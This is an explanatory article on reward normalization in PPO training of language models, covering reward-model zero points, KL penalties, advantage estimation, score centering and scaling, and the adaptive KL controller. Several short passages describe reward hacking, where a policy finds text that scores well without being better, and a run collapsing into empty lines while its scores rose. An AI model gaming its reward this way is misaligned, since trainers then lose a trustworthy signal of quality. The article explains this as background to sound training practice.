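# Reward normalization in PPO training of language models

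## How PPO trains a language model on reward-model scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a language model to people's judgments of its answers, usually in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on responses that people wrote, called reference demonstrations, to get a supervised model. They then ask labelers to compare responses to the same prompt, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response the labelers will pick. In the last stage, a copy of the supervised model, now called the policy, writes new responses. The reward model gives each response a numerical score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the algorithm that made RLHF popular. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and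 tested it on simulated robots and Atari games.

Reward normalization shifts, rescales or clips the reward model's scores before they are used to update the policy. OpenAI's early RLHF system for language, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), rescaled the scores to mean 0 and variance 1. OpenAI used a different adjustment in its later work on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Open-source code has since added more. Understanding what these adjustments do requires tracing how a score changes the policy's weights.

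### The reward model and its arbitrary zero

A reward model is normally a copy of the supervised model in which a single linear layer that outputs one number replaces the layer that predicts words. It reads a prompt and a response, and its output at the end-of-sequence (EOS) token is the score. Only that output is trained. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, an open reproduction of OpenAI's summarization system, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) found that the outputs at earlier tokens were almost always negative. In one response, they started near −5 and reached 0.65 only at the end.

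For each comparison, training minimizes

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r_chosen is the score of the response the labeler picked, and r_rejected is the score of the other. The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes as a popular choice. In this model, the probability that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring response is σ of the gap between the two scores. That probability is 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1, and 88% for a gap of 2.

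Adding a constant c to every score changes the gap to (r_chosen + c) − (r_rejected + c), where c cancels. The loss, its gradient, the ranking of responses and the model's accuracy therefore stay the same. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, but c also cancels there because the loss averages over all the pairs in a ranking. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself, and a reward model that scores every response near −40 can be exactly as good as one that centers its scores on zero.

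The reward model's training loss determines the scale of its scores, which are measured in log odds of preference. Doubling every score turns a gap of 2 into a gap of 4 and raises the implied probability from 88% to 98%, which greatly increases the loss whenever the labeler picked the other response. If labelers choose one of two responses 70% of the time, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and rises if the gap is larger or smaller.

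Training enforces that unit only loosely. Many pairs carry a single label, so a network that can memorize its pairs lowers its training loss by stretching the gaps between scores. How far it stretches them depends on model size, learning rate and the number of passes over the data. Huang and colleagues trained reward models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the same comparisons, with four random seeds each. The average validation scores for the three sizes were 2.1, 0.9 and 4.8. At 2.8 billion parameters, the average varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.4, while accuracy varied by only 0.003. The spread of scores within a model was steadier, at 1.66, 1.36 and 1.91. This roughly matches the algebra, in which the loss constrains the scale of the scores but not their zero point, though the scale still differed by up to 40% between models trained on the same data with the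 same recipe. Huang and colleagues also found that the probabilities implied by the gaps were under-calibrated, although larger gaps did go with higher accuracy. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) reports large swings in the score distribution during reward-model training and, to counter them, adds a loss term that pulls the distribution toward a Gaussian with mean zero.

### From one score to a reward for every token

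PPO treats each token as a separate action, but the reward model delivers one number for the whole response. What fills the other positions is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the supervised model. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, of a course on RLHF, writes the resulting per-token reward as

rₜ = −β·kₜ at every token, plus the score at the last token,

where kₜ is the log-probability the policy gives to token t minus the log-probability the supervised model gives to it, and β sets the price. (The name is short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is what kₜ averages to over the policy's own samples.) One purpose of the charge, according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, is to keep the policy's outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. Farther out, the policy can find text that scores well without being any better, which is reward hacking.

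For example, a four-token response might have a score of 2.0 and log-probability ratios kₜ of 0.2, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, with β = 0.05.

| Token | Log-probability ratio | Per-token reward | Return (γ = 1) | Critic | Advantage (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.01 | 1.97 | 1.5 | 0.47 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.005 | 1.98 | 1.5 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.02 | 1.975 | 1.5 | 0.475 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.995 | 1.995 | 1.5 | 0.495 |

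The second token gets a small bonus because the policy gives it a lower probability than the supervised model did. Three of the four rewards are tiny and one is large. Real responses show the same pattern. In a completion that Huang and colleagues plotted, the reward model contributes 4.50 at the EOS token, and everything else is KL penalty.

The return at a token is the sum of rewards from there to the end of the response:

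Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ shrinks rewards that arrive later, and in RLHF it is almost always 1. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the score applies to the whole response, so there is no principled reason to give early tokens less credit. With γ = 1, the first token's return is the score minus the entire penalty, 2.0 − 0.03 = 1.97.

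A return alone is a poor guide to whether a token was a good choice. If responses to an easy prompt typically earn 3, a return of 1.97 is low. PPO therefore trains a critic, another network that takes the prompt and the response so far and predicts the return still to come. Its loss is the squared difference between prediction and target, (Vₜ − target)², where the target already includes the KL deductions. OpenAI initialized the critic with the reward model's weights. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) compared this with initializing the critic from the supervised model, using a policy of 7 billion parameters. Both converged to similar results and differed only in numerical stability early in training.

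### Advantages and the clipped objective

The advantage of a token is how much better things turned out than the critic predicted. PPO implementations mostly compute it by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It starts from the critic's one-step surprise,

δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ,

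with V equal to zero after the last token, and adds up the surprises from token t onward with shrinking weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 1 and γ = 1, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel in the sum, leaving the return minus the prediction, Gₜ − Vₜ. If the critic predicts 1.5 everywhere, the four advantages are 0.47, 0.48, 0.475 and 0.495. At λ = 0, each token's advantage is just its own temporal-difference error, and the values become −0.01, 0.005, −0.02 and 0.495. Nearly all the credit then goes to the last token, because the critic's prediction doesn't change before it. The common setting of λ = 0.95 gives 0.401, 0.433, 0.450 and 0.495.

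At λ = 1, the critic's errors don't bias the gradient, but the advantage estimate includes all the randomness of the rest of the response. Lower values reduce that randomness but let the critic's errors bias the gradient. Schulman and colleagues point out that a γ below 1 biases the gradient even when the critic is perfect.

Advantages finally enter PPO's objective, which the policy update maximizes token by token:

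min( ρₜAₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aₜ )

Here ρₜ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. The KL penalty instead uses a comparison with the supervised model, which never changes. PPO needs ρₜ because it takes several gradient steps on the same batch of responses, and the policy drifts away from the one that wrote them. With ε = 0.2 and the fourth token's advantage of 0.495, the objective rises with ρₜ until the token is 20% more likely, where the objective reaches 0.594 and stays flat. For a negative advantage, the objective becomes flat once the token is 20% less likely. If a probability has moved in the wrong direction, the clip does not apply and the gradient pushes it back.

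Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. With ε = 0.2, the average score was 0.82. Without any clip or penalty, it was −0.39, worse than random, largely because of one task. The clip limits how far probabilities move before a token's gradient vanishes, but it doesn't limit the size of the advantage. On the first gradient step after sampling, every ρₜ equals 1, so nothing is clipped. Each token's contribution to the gradient is then proportional to Aₜ, so making the advantages ten times larger makes the gradient ten times larger.

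### Where implementations change the numbers

Implementations step in at four places between the reward model and that gradient.

| Place | Value in the example | Usual operation |
|---|---|---|
| Score, before PPO begins | 2.0 | A fixed shift, sometimes also a fixed division |
| Score, during training | 2.0, among the other scores of its batch | Normalization with batch or running statistics, clipping, missing-EOS penalty |
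| Per-token rewards | −0.01, 0.005, −0.02, 1.995 | Whitening across the batch |
| Advantages | 0.47, 0.48, 0.475, 0.495 | Whitening across the batch |

OpenAI's summarization and InstructGPT teams added a bias to the reward model so that reference demonstrations score zero on average. Zheng and colleagues settled on normalizing the scores during PPO with a historical mean and variance, then clipping them. Huang and colleagues also change scores at this stage, replacing the score of any response that never reaches an EOS token with −1, which is a penalty only if ordinary scores lie above −1. Their code also whitens advantages and, optionally, per-token rewards, which means normalizing them with the current batch's mean and standard deviation.

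Researchers often normalize reward scores after training goes wrong. In the early PPO runs of *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025), the policy learned to output empty lines, random characters and broken word endings, while the scores and the divergence from the supervised model rose sharply. The team then normalized the scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 at the start of training, after which learning was slow. Zheng and colleagues describe a milder collapse in plain PPO, where scores rose and the losses converged but the responses did not improve in human or GPT-4 evaluations.

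One reason for normalizing scores that practitioners give, or that follows from the formulas, is that a constant offset in the scores shifts the critic's targets. Suppose the reward model in the example scored every response 10 higher. It would rank responses identically, but the first token's return would be 11.97, and a critic that still predicted 1.5 would produce an advantage of 10.47. Every token of every response, good or bad, would get a similar advantage until the critic caught up. Starting the critic from the reward model carries over much of the offset, but imperfectly, because the reward model's untrained outputs at earlier tokens are negative. Many implementations also clip the critic, so that its loss stops improving once a prediction has moved a set distance from its value at sampling time. In Huang and colleagues' runs, that distance is 0.2 in units of the score for each batch,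 so a critic that is 10 units off needs about fifty batches to recover, out of roughly 1,950 in the whole run.

The reward model's scale also affects how large the KL penalty is relative to the score. In the example, the penalty subtracts 0.03 from a score of 2.0. If the reward model's scores were one-tenth as large, the same drift at the same β would subtract 0.03 from a score of 0.2, making the penalty ten times as large relative to the score. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* normalizes the reward model to keep its scale consistent across training, including in some experiments that retrain it as new comparisons come in.

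The third concern is the size of updates. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) argues for standardizing scores because subtracting a baseline keeps the order of responses but can change the variance of the gradients, and so the stability of training. Lambert gives a similar reason for whitening advantages, which is that a batch with uniformly high or low rewards can otherwise produce an outsized gradient. AdamW, the optimizer Huang and colleagues use, already partly controls update size by dividing each step by a running estimate of gradient size. This largely cancels a constant factor on all advantages, but not one that changes sharply from batch to batch.

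The effect of an operation depends on where it is applied. Halving the score before the KL penalty is added changes the critic's targets, the weight of the penalty relative to the score, and the size of the advantages. Halving the per-token rewards also changes the critic's targets, but it shrinks the score and penalty together, so their relative weight stays the same. Halving the advantages changes only how strongly each token affects the policy update, and the critic still has the same returns to predict, such as 1.97 at the first token.

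## Shifting scores so that reference demonstrations average zero

The training loss doesn't determine a reward model's zero point, so developers can choose it. OpenAI set it at the average score of human-written responses. After training the reward model, developers use it to score the reference demonstrations, then subtract the average from every later score. The layer that produces the score is linear, score = w·h + b, where h is the network's internal vector at the final token, so this is equivalent to subtracting the average from b.

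*Learning to summarize from human feedback* covers the step in one sentence and gives no reason for it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI justifies it by saying that "the RM loss is invariant to shifts in reward". This explains why the shift doesn't harm the reward model, but not what PPO gains from it. Huang and colleagues followed the same procedure in their reproduction, scoring the reference summaries in the supervised dataset, whose training split holds about 117,000, and using the mean to set the bias. This takes little compute compared with PPO, which scores a million responses in their setup.

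The shift makes scores easier to interpret. The difference between two responses' scores is the log odds that one is preferred to the other, so when the references average zero, the policy's average score on the reference prompts is its average log odds of being preferred to the human-written responses. When this average reaches zero during training, the reward model rates the two as equal on average. Huang and colleagues take their PPO prompts from the dataset that contains the references, so this interpretation applies to their training curves. It applies only loosely to InstructGPT, whose demonstrations cover about 13,000 prompts, some of them written by labelers, while PPO used 31,000 prompts that all came from OpenAI's API.

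### When the shift cancels out

In the earlier example, a four-token response has a score of 2.0 and the critic predicts 1.5 everywhere. If the reference demonstrations averaged 0.8, the shift lowers the score to 1.2 and the first token's return from 1.97 to 1.17. If developers copy the critic from the reward model after changing the bias, the critic's predictions also fall by 0.8, to 0.7, so the first token's advantage is still 0.47.

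The other tokens' advantages don't change either, whatever the value of λ. With γ = 1, the constant cancels in every one-step TD error rₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ, and in score minus prediction at the last token. The critic's loss depends only on the difference between prediction and target, so its gradient is also the same. Shifted and unshifted runs would therefore make identical updates throughout training, apart from rounding and any weight decay on the bias.

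When the critic starts as a copy of the reward model, as in the pipelines of OpenAI and Huang and colleagues, the shift can affect training only through another step that depends on where zero is. For instance, it doesn't correct the critic's poor predictions at early tokens, because the bias moves the reward model's untrained outputs at those tokens by the same amount as the final score.

If developers copy the critic before subtracting 0.8 from the scores, the critic starts 0.8 too high. The constant would also not cancel if the discount factor were below 1, because discounting would shrink the constant at earlier tokens but not the critic's copy of it.

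### A critic that starts at zero

The choice of zero point matters more when the critic's initial predictions don't already reflect it. In a blog post that reproduces OpenAI's 2019 code, Huang and colleagues found that the weights and bias of the critic's output layer started at zero, so it initially predicted zero for every token. If the average return is far from zero, such a critic starts out wrong by the same large amount on almost every response.

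On average, this error doesn't change the direction of the first policy update. It adds the same constant to every score, and because making one response more likely makes others less likely, the constant's effects cancel over all the responses the policy could write. In a finite batch they don't cancel exactly, which adds noise to the update. After PPO's first gradient step on a batch, they no longer cancel even on average.

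Huang and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter reward models had a mean validation score of 4.78 and a standard deviation of 1.91. If the scores of a policy's responses had that distribution, the mean square of the advantages at λ = 1 would be about 3.7 with a critic that predicted the mean, and 26.5, or seven times as large, with a critic that always predicted zero. The 2.8-billion-parameter models had a mean of 0.93 and a standard deviation of 1.36, so predicting zero instead of the mean would raise the mean square by only about half.

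With λ = 0.95, the last token would get the full offset, but the first token of a 53-token response would get only about 7% of it. The update would mostly reinforce whatever came near the end of the sampled responses. Whitening the advantages, as Huang and colleagues do, subtracts the average offset but doesn't remove this difference between early and late tokens.

Such a problem would be temporary, because under the value clipping in their runs, a critic would close a 4.78-point gap in about 24 batches, a small part of the run. Any lasting harm would have to come from damage to the policy during those early batches.

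Centering scores on reference demonstrations is also not ideal for a critic that starts at zero, because the critic has to predict the average return of the starting policy, which usually writes worse responses than people do. In two examples from Huang and colleagues, a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave the human summaries −1.66 and 1.34, and gave a 1-billion-parameter supervised model's summaries of the same posts −3.42 and −3.99. A zero critic would have been several points too high for that model even after the shift. The normalization in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* fits a zero critic better, because it centers the scores on samples from the pretrained model, which is also the starting policy.

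### The missing-EOS penalty

The effect of a fixed penalty for unfinished responses depends on the zero point throughout training. In Huang and colleagues' code, the policy always samples 53 tokens, and the response ends at the first EOS token. If there is none, the reward model's output has no defined meaning, so the code uses −1 instead. The penalty is also meant to keep summaries short. Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's summarization team used the same penalty, because summaries from the model it released always ended within the token limit.

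The penalty of −1 comes from the 2019 system. Huang and colleagues describe how its code gave that score to any continuation without a period between tokens 16 and 24. Scores in that system had mean 0 and variance 1 over the pretrained model's samples, so −1 was one standard deviation below average. Without this normalization, the severity of the penalty varies from one reward model to the next. The table shows where −1 would fall among the validation scores Huang and colleagues report.

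| Reward model | Mean score, ± standard deviation over four seeds | Standard deviation of scores | Distance from the mean down to −1 | Distance in standard deviations of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2.11 ± 0.94 | 1.66 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 2.8B | 0.93 ± 2.39 | 1.36 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 6.9B | 4.78 ± 1.55 | 1.91 | 5.8 | 3.0 |

The same constant is three times as severe a penalty for the 6.9-billion-parameter model as for the 2.8-billion-parameter one. The random seed matters about as much as model size. A 2.8-billion-parameter reward model one standard deviation below its group's average would have a mean score of −1.46, so a score of −1 would be better than that of a typical finished summary. A model one standard deviation above the average would have a mean score of 3.31, which would make the penalty 4.3 points.

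These distances describe PPO only if it uses the scores unshifted. Huang and colleagues don't state whether they computed the means before or after setting the bias, but it was probably before. If they had already moved the reference mean to zero, the average validation summary would score 4.78 points higher than the average human one, which implies that labelers would prefer it about 99% of the time. OpenAI's labelers preferred the summaries of its 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model to the human ones only 61% of the time. The mean also varies widely between seeds, which would be surprising if the scores shared a fixed reference point.

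After the shift, the −1 given to an unfinished response is exactly one point below the average reference summary's score for every model size and seed. This makes the penalty consistent but also mild, since one point is between half and three quarters of a standard deviation in these models. An unfinished response gets the same score as a summary that labelers would choose over an average human-written one 27% of the time.

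Giving a score of −1 to summaries that fail to end can raise the reward of a weak starting policy. The two supervised summaries that scored −3.42 and −3.99 would have gained 2.4 and 3.0 points if they had failed to end. PPO summaries of the same posts scored 2.87 and 1.33, so by the end of training −1 had become a penalty. The human summaries scored −1.66 and 1.34, which is consistent with a reward model whose reference mean is already zero, though two examples can't establish it. Huang and colleagues report that their final models always learned to end their summaries. They credit this partly to the supervised stage, where they kept the EOS token separate from the padding token so that the model would learn when to stop.

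The Allen Institute for AI's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, a documentation page for its training code, gives a much larger penalty of −10 as an example for responses that don't stop. That is lower than the lowest average minimum in Huang and colleagues' three groups of reward models, which was −5.5. The penalty's effect also depends less on where the zero point is. The distance from the mean score down to −10 is 14.8 points for the 6.9-billion-parameter models and 10.9 for the 2.8-billion-parameter ones, a ratio of about 1.4 instead of 3. However, each unfinished response produces a very large negative advantage. Neither team compares different penalties to measure how much the choice affects the final model.

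### Offsets that differ from prompt to prompt

Subtracting a single mean from every score can't remove an offset that depends on the prompt x. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) calls this offset C(x). For example, a reward model might score all summaries of one post around 3 and all summaries of another around −3, even if their quality is the same. Setting the overall mean to zero would preserve this difference.

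Their concern was ensembles, in which several reward models score each response and some rule combines the scores. Suppose three equally good models have offsets of 0, 5 and −40 on a certain prompt. The minimum then always comes from the third model and the median from the first, whatever the response. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a penalty on the sum of the two scores in each training pair. Written as a loss to minimize, the objective is

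loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + η·(r_chosen + r_rejected)²,

where η is a small positive number. (They print the penalty with a plus sign in an objective to maximize, which would push the scores away from zero, so the sign is presumably a slip.)

The first term depends only on the gap between the two scores, and the second term, the penalty, depends only on their sum. For a pair with scores of 5 and 3, the penalty pushes both down equally, toward 1 and −1, and leaves the gap at 2. When the same response appears in several pairs, the penalty can also change the gaps. For example, three responses with scores of 2, 0 and −2 already average zero, but two of the three pairs have nonzero sums, so the penalty compresses the gaps slightly. This is a reason to keep η small.

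Unlike OpenAI's bias, this method sets zero at the midpoint of the responses that labelers compared for a prompt. Those responses may be much worse or much better than a human demonstration. The network also has to learn the centering from its training pairs, and may center scores less accurately on prompts unlike those in the pairs. ChatGLM-RLHF's extra loss term likewise centers scores during reward-model training. Reward models trained on absolute labels for single responses, such as whether a text is toxic, have no arbitrary zero, so they don't need centering.

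Eisenstein and colleagues used the penalty in reward models of 220 million to 3 billion parameters and trained policies against them with PPO. They introduced it so that scores from different models could be combined, and they compared single models with ensembles. They didn't measure how the penalty affects PPO's stability.

### Subtracting a baseline for each prompt

Developers can also remove C(x) after the reward model is trained, by subtracting the score of a known response to the same prompt. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, a tutorial for CarperAI's trlX library, does this for Reddit summaries. The reward is the score of the policy's summary minus the score of the summary that the post's author wrote. C(x) appears in both scores and cancels. The difference is the predicted log odds that a labeler would prefer the policy's summary to the human one, so zero has the same meaning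 for every post.

The tutorial subtracts the human summary's score because raw scores have high variance, but subtraction doesn't always lower the variance. If one post has an excellent human summary, every response to that post gets a low reward. When policy scores and human scores vary equally across posts, subtraction reduces the variance only if their correlation is above 0.5. In the two examples from Huang and colleagues, subtraction changes the PPO summaries' scores from 2.87 and 1.33 to 4.53 and roughly zero, which roughly triples the gap between them. Two posts are too few to show whether subtraction usually helps, but they show how much variance a single human summary can add.

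How much subtraction helps PPO also depends on how slowly or badly the critic would otherwise learn C(x). The subtracted number is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't change which response is best, and a critic can learn it from the prompt. In the tutorial, the critic starts from the supervised model, which contains no information about the reward model's offsets. A critic copied from the reward model would already contain some of them, so subtracting reference scores only from the rewards would create a mismatch between the rewards and the critic's predictions. The method also requires a human response for every PPO prompt, and InstructGPT's PPO prompts didn't have them.

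Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, avoid that requirement by computing the baseline from the supervised model's responses. Before PPO starts, they sample up to five responses to each prompt, score them, and store the mean score. During PPO, they subtract this mean from the score of each new response to the same prompt. Because the policy starts as the supervised model, its average reward starts near zero on every prompt, which is what a critic that has not been trained on the scores would predict.

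The number of baseline samples seems to matter. On about 100 prompts that tested helpfulness, human annotators and GPT-4 together preferred the new method's responses to those of ordinary PPO by 2.9 percentage points with one sample, 14.7 with three and 18.5 with five. Shen and colleagues attribute the weak result with one sample to noise, which is also a problem when subtracting the score of a single human summary. But each margin has a standard error of around 9 points, and the margins on harmlessness prompts (15.7, 11.7 and 17.7) show no clear trend.

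None of these works compares the same policy trained with and without the shift, with everything else unchanged. OpenAI reports no unshifted run for either system, the Weights & Biases tutorial has no run on raw scores, and Huang and colleagues' one PPO ablation tests the whitening of per-token rewards. The closest test compares contrastive rewards with ordinary PPO. In tests with 7-billion-parameter Llama models, GPT-4 preferred the contrastive version on 39% of Reddit posts and ordinary PPO on 12%, with the rest ties. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 20.6% and 10.8%. Human-assisted results show larger gains but are less reliable as printed, because the shares for the Reddit summaries add up to 103% and those for helpfulness differ between two tables.

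With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, contrastive rewards and PPO scored almost the same on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, at 6.90 and 6.88. The supervised model already scored 6.83. The difference was clearer on a set of attacks meant to draw out harmful answers, which succeeded 4.3% of the time against the model trained with contrastive rewards and 11.6% of the time against the one trained with PPO.

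Even these differences can't be attributed to the shift, because Shen and colleagues also rescaled the result. They multiplied each contrastive reward by the running mean of the original scores divided by the running mean of the contrastive rewards. This changes the size of the reward relative to the KL penalty and makes it depend again on the arbitrary zero point of the original scores. If the original scores average 2 and the contrastive rewards average 0.5, the factor is 4. Adding 10 to every original score doesn't change the contrastive rewards, but it raises the factor to 24. At the start of training, when the contrastive rewards average about zero, the factor can be extremely large or negative.

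## Fixing the scale of scores before training

Centering the scores doesn't change their spread, which depends on how the reward model was trained. Normalizing the scores to mean 0 and variance 1 sets both the mean and the spread. Before PPO starts, developers measure the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a sample of scores. During training, they replace each score r with (r − μ)/σ, keeping μ and σ fixed.

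Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, call this fixed version "reward normalization" and distinguish it from whitening, where the scaling factor changes with every batch. The distinction mattered because they used the trained critic to guide the search for good responses after PPO. With fixed constants, anyone who knows μ and σ can convert the critic's predictions back into the reward model's units. Whitening would make the critic's units depend on batches that were not saved, so they turned it off when they trained their models for sentiment and toxicity.

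### Gain and bias in OpenAI's 2019 code

The code for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* stores the constants as a gain g and a bias b, and computes each score as g times the raw output plus b. Huang and colleagues describe how it sets them:

1. Set g to 1 and b to 0, so that the reward model returns raw outputs.
2. Draw prompts from the task's dataset, generate responses with the pretrained model, and score them.
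3. Compute the mean μ_data and standard deviation σ_data of those scores.
4. Set g = σ_target / σ_data and b = μ_target − g·μ_data, with a target mean of 0 and a target deviation of 1.

If the raw scores have a mean of 2.1 and a standard deviation of 1.66, then g = 1/1.66 = 0.60 and b = −2.1/1.66 = −1.27. The response that scored 2.0 in the earlier example now scores −0.06, just below average, and a raw score of 5 becomes 1.75. The gaps between scores are no longer log odds. A gap of 1 corresponds to 1.66 in the original units, or an 84% chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring response, compared with 73% for a gap of 1 between raw scores.

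The code normalizes the reward model's scores both before and after training it. The output layer starts out random, so the initial spread of scores is arbitrary, and the first normalization presumably keeps that spread from affecting the loss. Training then changes the spread, and the second normalization sets the scale that PPO will use. This matters most in the experiments where OpenAI retrained the reward model during PPO, because each of the 19 retrainings started from a new random output layer.

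The constants also depend on which responses developers score. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang et al., 2025) describes computing them from a calibration dataset, such as the preference data used to train the reward model. Those responses may come from many models and vary more in quality than the pretrained model's responses, which would make σ larger and the normalized scores smaller.

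### Why dividing by σ is like multiplying β by σ

With a KL penalty, PPO tries to maximize E[R] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), where R is the score PPO receives, π is the policy and π_ref is the supervised or pretrained model it started from. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, derives the policy that achieves the maximum. Writing out the divergence and taking out a factor of −β gives

E[R] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = −β·E[ log π − log π_ref − R/β ].

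The expression in brackets is the log of π divided by π_ref·exp(R/β). Dividing π_ref·exp(R/β) by a constant Z(x) for each prompt makes it a probability distribution, and the expectation is then the KL divergence from π to that distribution, minus log Z(x). A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

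Substituting the normalized score (r − μ)/σ for R gives an exponent of (r − μ)/(βσ). The term containing μ is the same for every response, so Z(x) absorbs it. This leaves r/(βσ), so normalizing the scores has the same effect on the optimum as keeping the raw scores and multiplying β by σ.

The equivalence also holds for the individual rewards PPO receives. Apart from the shift, a normalized score minus its penalty is r/σ − βk = (r − βσk)/σ, where k is the response's total log-probability ratio. Dividing every reward by σ also divides the critic's targets and the advantages by σ. Whitening the advantages removes that factor from the policy update, and AdamW removes most of it from the critic's steps. The effect of limits set in fixed units still depends on the scale of the scores. If clipping limits the critic to moves of 0.2 per batch, it can move 0.2 standard deviations of normalized scores,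 but only 0.12 standard deviations of raw scores with σ = 1.66.

Huang and colleagues used β = 0.05 for all three model sizes in their summarization runs and shifted the scores without rescaling them. The table converts that setting in both directions.

| Reward model | Standard deviation of raw scores | β = 0.05 on normalized scores equals this β on raw scores | β = 0.05 on raw scores equals this β on normalized scores |
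|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.66 | 0.083 | 0.030 |
| 2.8B | 1.36 | 0.068 | 0.037 |
| 6.9B | 1.91 | 0.096 | 0.026 |

A paper that reports β = 0.05 without describing the scale of its scores leaves out part of the setting. If the two larger models have the same β on one scale, their values differ by 40% on the other. Two settings that look different can also be similar after conversion. OpenAI's 2019 team used a fixed β of 0.03 on normalized scores for Reddit summaries, and Huang and colleagues' 0.05 converts to between 0.026 and 0.037 on that scale. The match is approximate because the 2019 team measured σ on the pretrained model's summaries, while the standard deviations in the table come from a validation set of comparisons.

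### What the spread of scores means

Whether normalization makes reward models more comparable depends on why their spreads differ. The 6.9-billion-parameter model may have widely spread scores because it is better at telling good summaries from bad ones. In that case, its raw scores are meaningful log odds, and β = 0.05 penalizes every policy equally for drift, by 0.05 log odds per nat (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Normalizing would then make the penalty, in log odds, 40% larger for the better reward model than for the 2.8-billion-parameter one. If the wider spread instead comes from memorizing training pairs, normalizing removes an artifact.

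Huang and colleagues' results suggest that some of the spread is an artifact. Their 1-billion-parameter reward models had more spread-out scores despite being the least accurate. These models agreed with labelers on 62.8% of validation pairs, compared with 66.9% for the 2.8-billion-parameter models.

Normalization is riskier when a reward model has learned little. If labels are so noisy that its scores have a standard deviation of only 0.3, dividing by 0.3 enlarges every difference more than threefold, including differences that are mostly error. A KL coefficient β of 0.05 then acts like 0.015 on the raw scores, so the policy can drift further when the reward model is less reliable.

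Differences in average score between prompts also distort the scale. They don't affect the optimal policy, since Z(x) is separate for each prompt, but they increase σ. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 among responses to the same prompt, and the prompts' averages have a standard deviation of 1.33. The overall standard deviation is √(1² + 1.33²), or about 1.66. Normalizing then makes the penalty 66% heavier than it would be for a reward model that spaces the responses to each prompt identically but gives every prompt the same average. Dividing by the typical standard deviation within a prompt would avoid this, but it requires sampling several responses to each prompt.

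It is hard to tell from the formula how much a 40% change in β matters in practice, because the optimum is extreme. At β = 0.05, if two responses are equally likely under π_ref and their scores differ by 1, the optimal policy favors the better one by e²⁰, or about 500 million to one. Real runs stop far short of that. OpenAI's 2019 team compared PPO with the optimum on a task where the reward was a known sentiment classifier. They estimated the optimal policy's reward by sampling many continuations from the original model and reweighting them by exp(R/β). After 2 million training samples, PPO's reward was still well below the optimum for the same KL divergence, although longer training closed most of the gap. Allowing more divergence raised the reward but made the text less natural. An error in the score's scale mostly changes where a run falls on that trade-off.

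### The adaptive KL controller

OpenAI's 2019 team found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences. The team had normalized the scores, so differences in scale can't have been the main cause. Huang and colleagues later found similar evidence in runs with unscaled scores. The spread of scores from their 1-billion-parameter reward models varied by only about 5% between seeds, but two of the policies trained against those models reached divergences of around 50 and 85 nats. GPT-3.5 preferred these two policies' summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time, even though the policies earned a higher total reward, after subtracting the KL penalty, than those in the other runs.

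To make runs comparable, the 2019 team chose a target for the divergence in some experiments and let a controller adjust β. After each batch, the code computes

error = clip(KL / target − 1, −0.2, 0.2)

β ← β·(1 + error·n / horizon).

For the style tasks, Huang and colleagues report a starting β of 0.15, a target of 6 nats and a horizon of 10,000. The paper used batches of 1,024 responses for these tasks, so if n is the number of responses in a batch, n/horizon is about 0.1, which matches the constant in the paper's version of the formula. β rises when the divergence is above the target, which pulls the policy back, and falls when the divergence is below it. The clip limits the change in β to about 2% per batch. The paper gives targets of 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for positive sentiment. The continuations are 24 tokens long, so 6 nats is an average of 0.25 per token.

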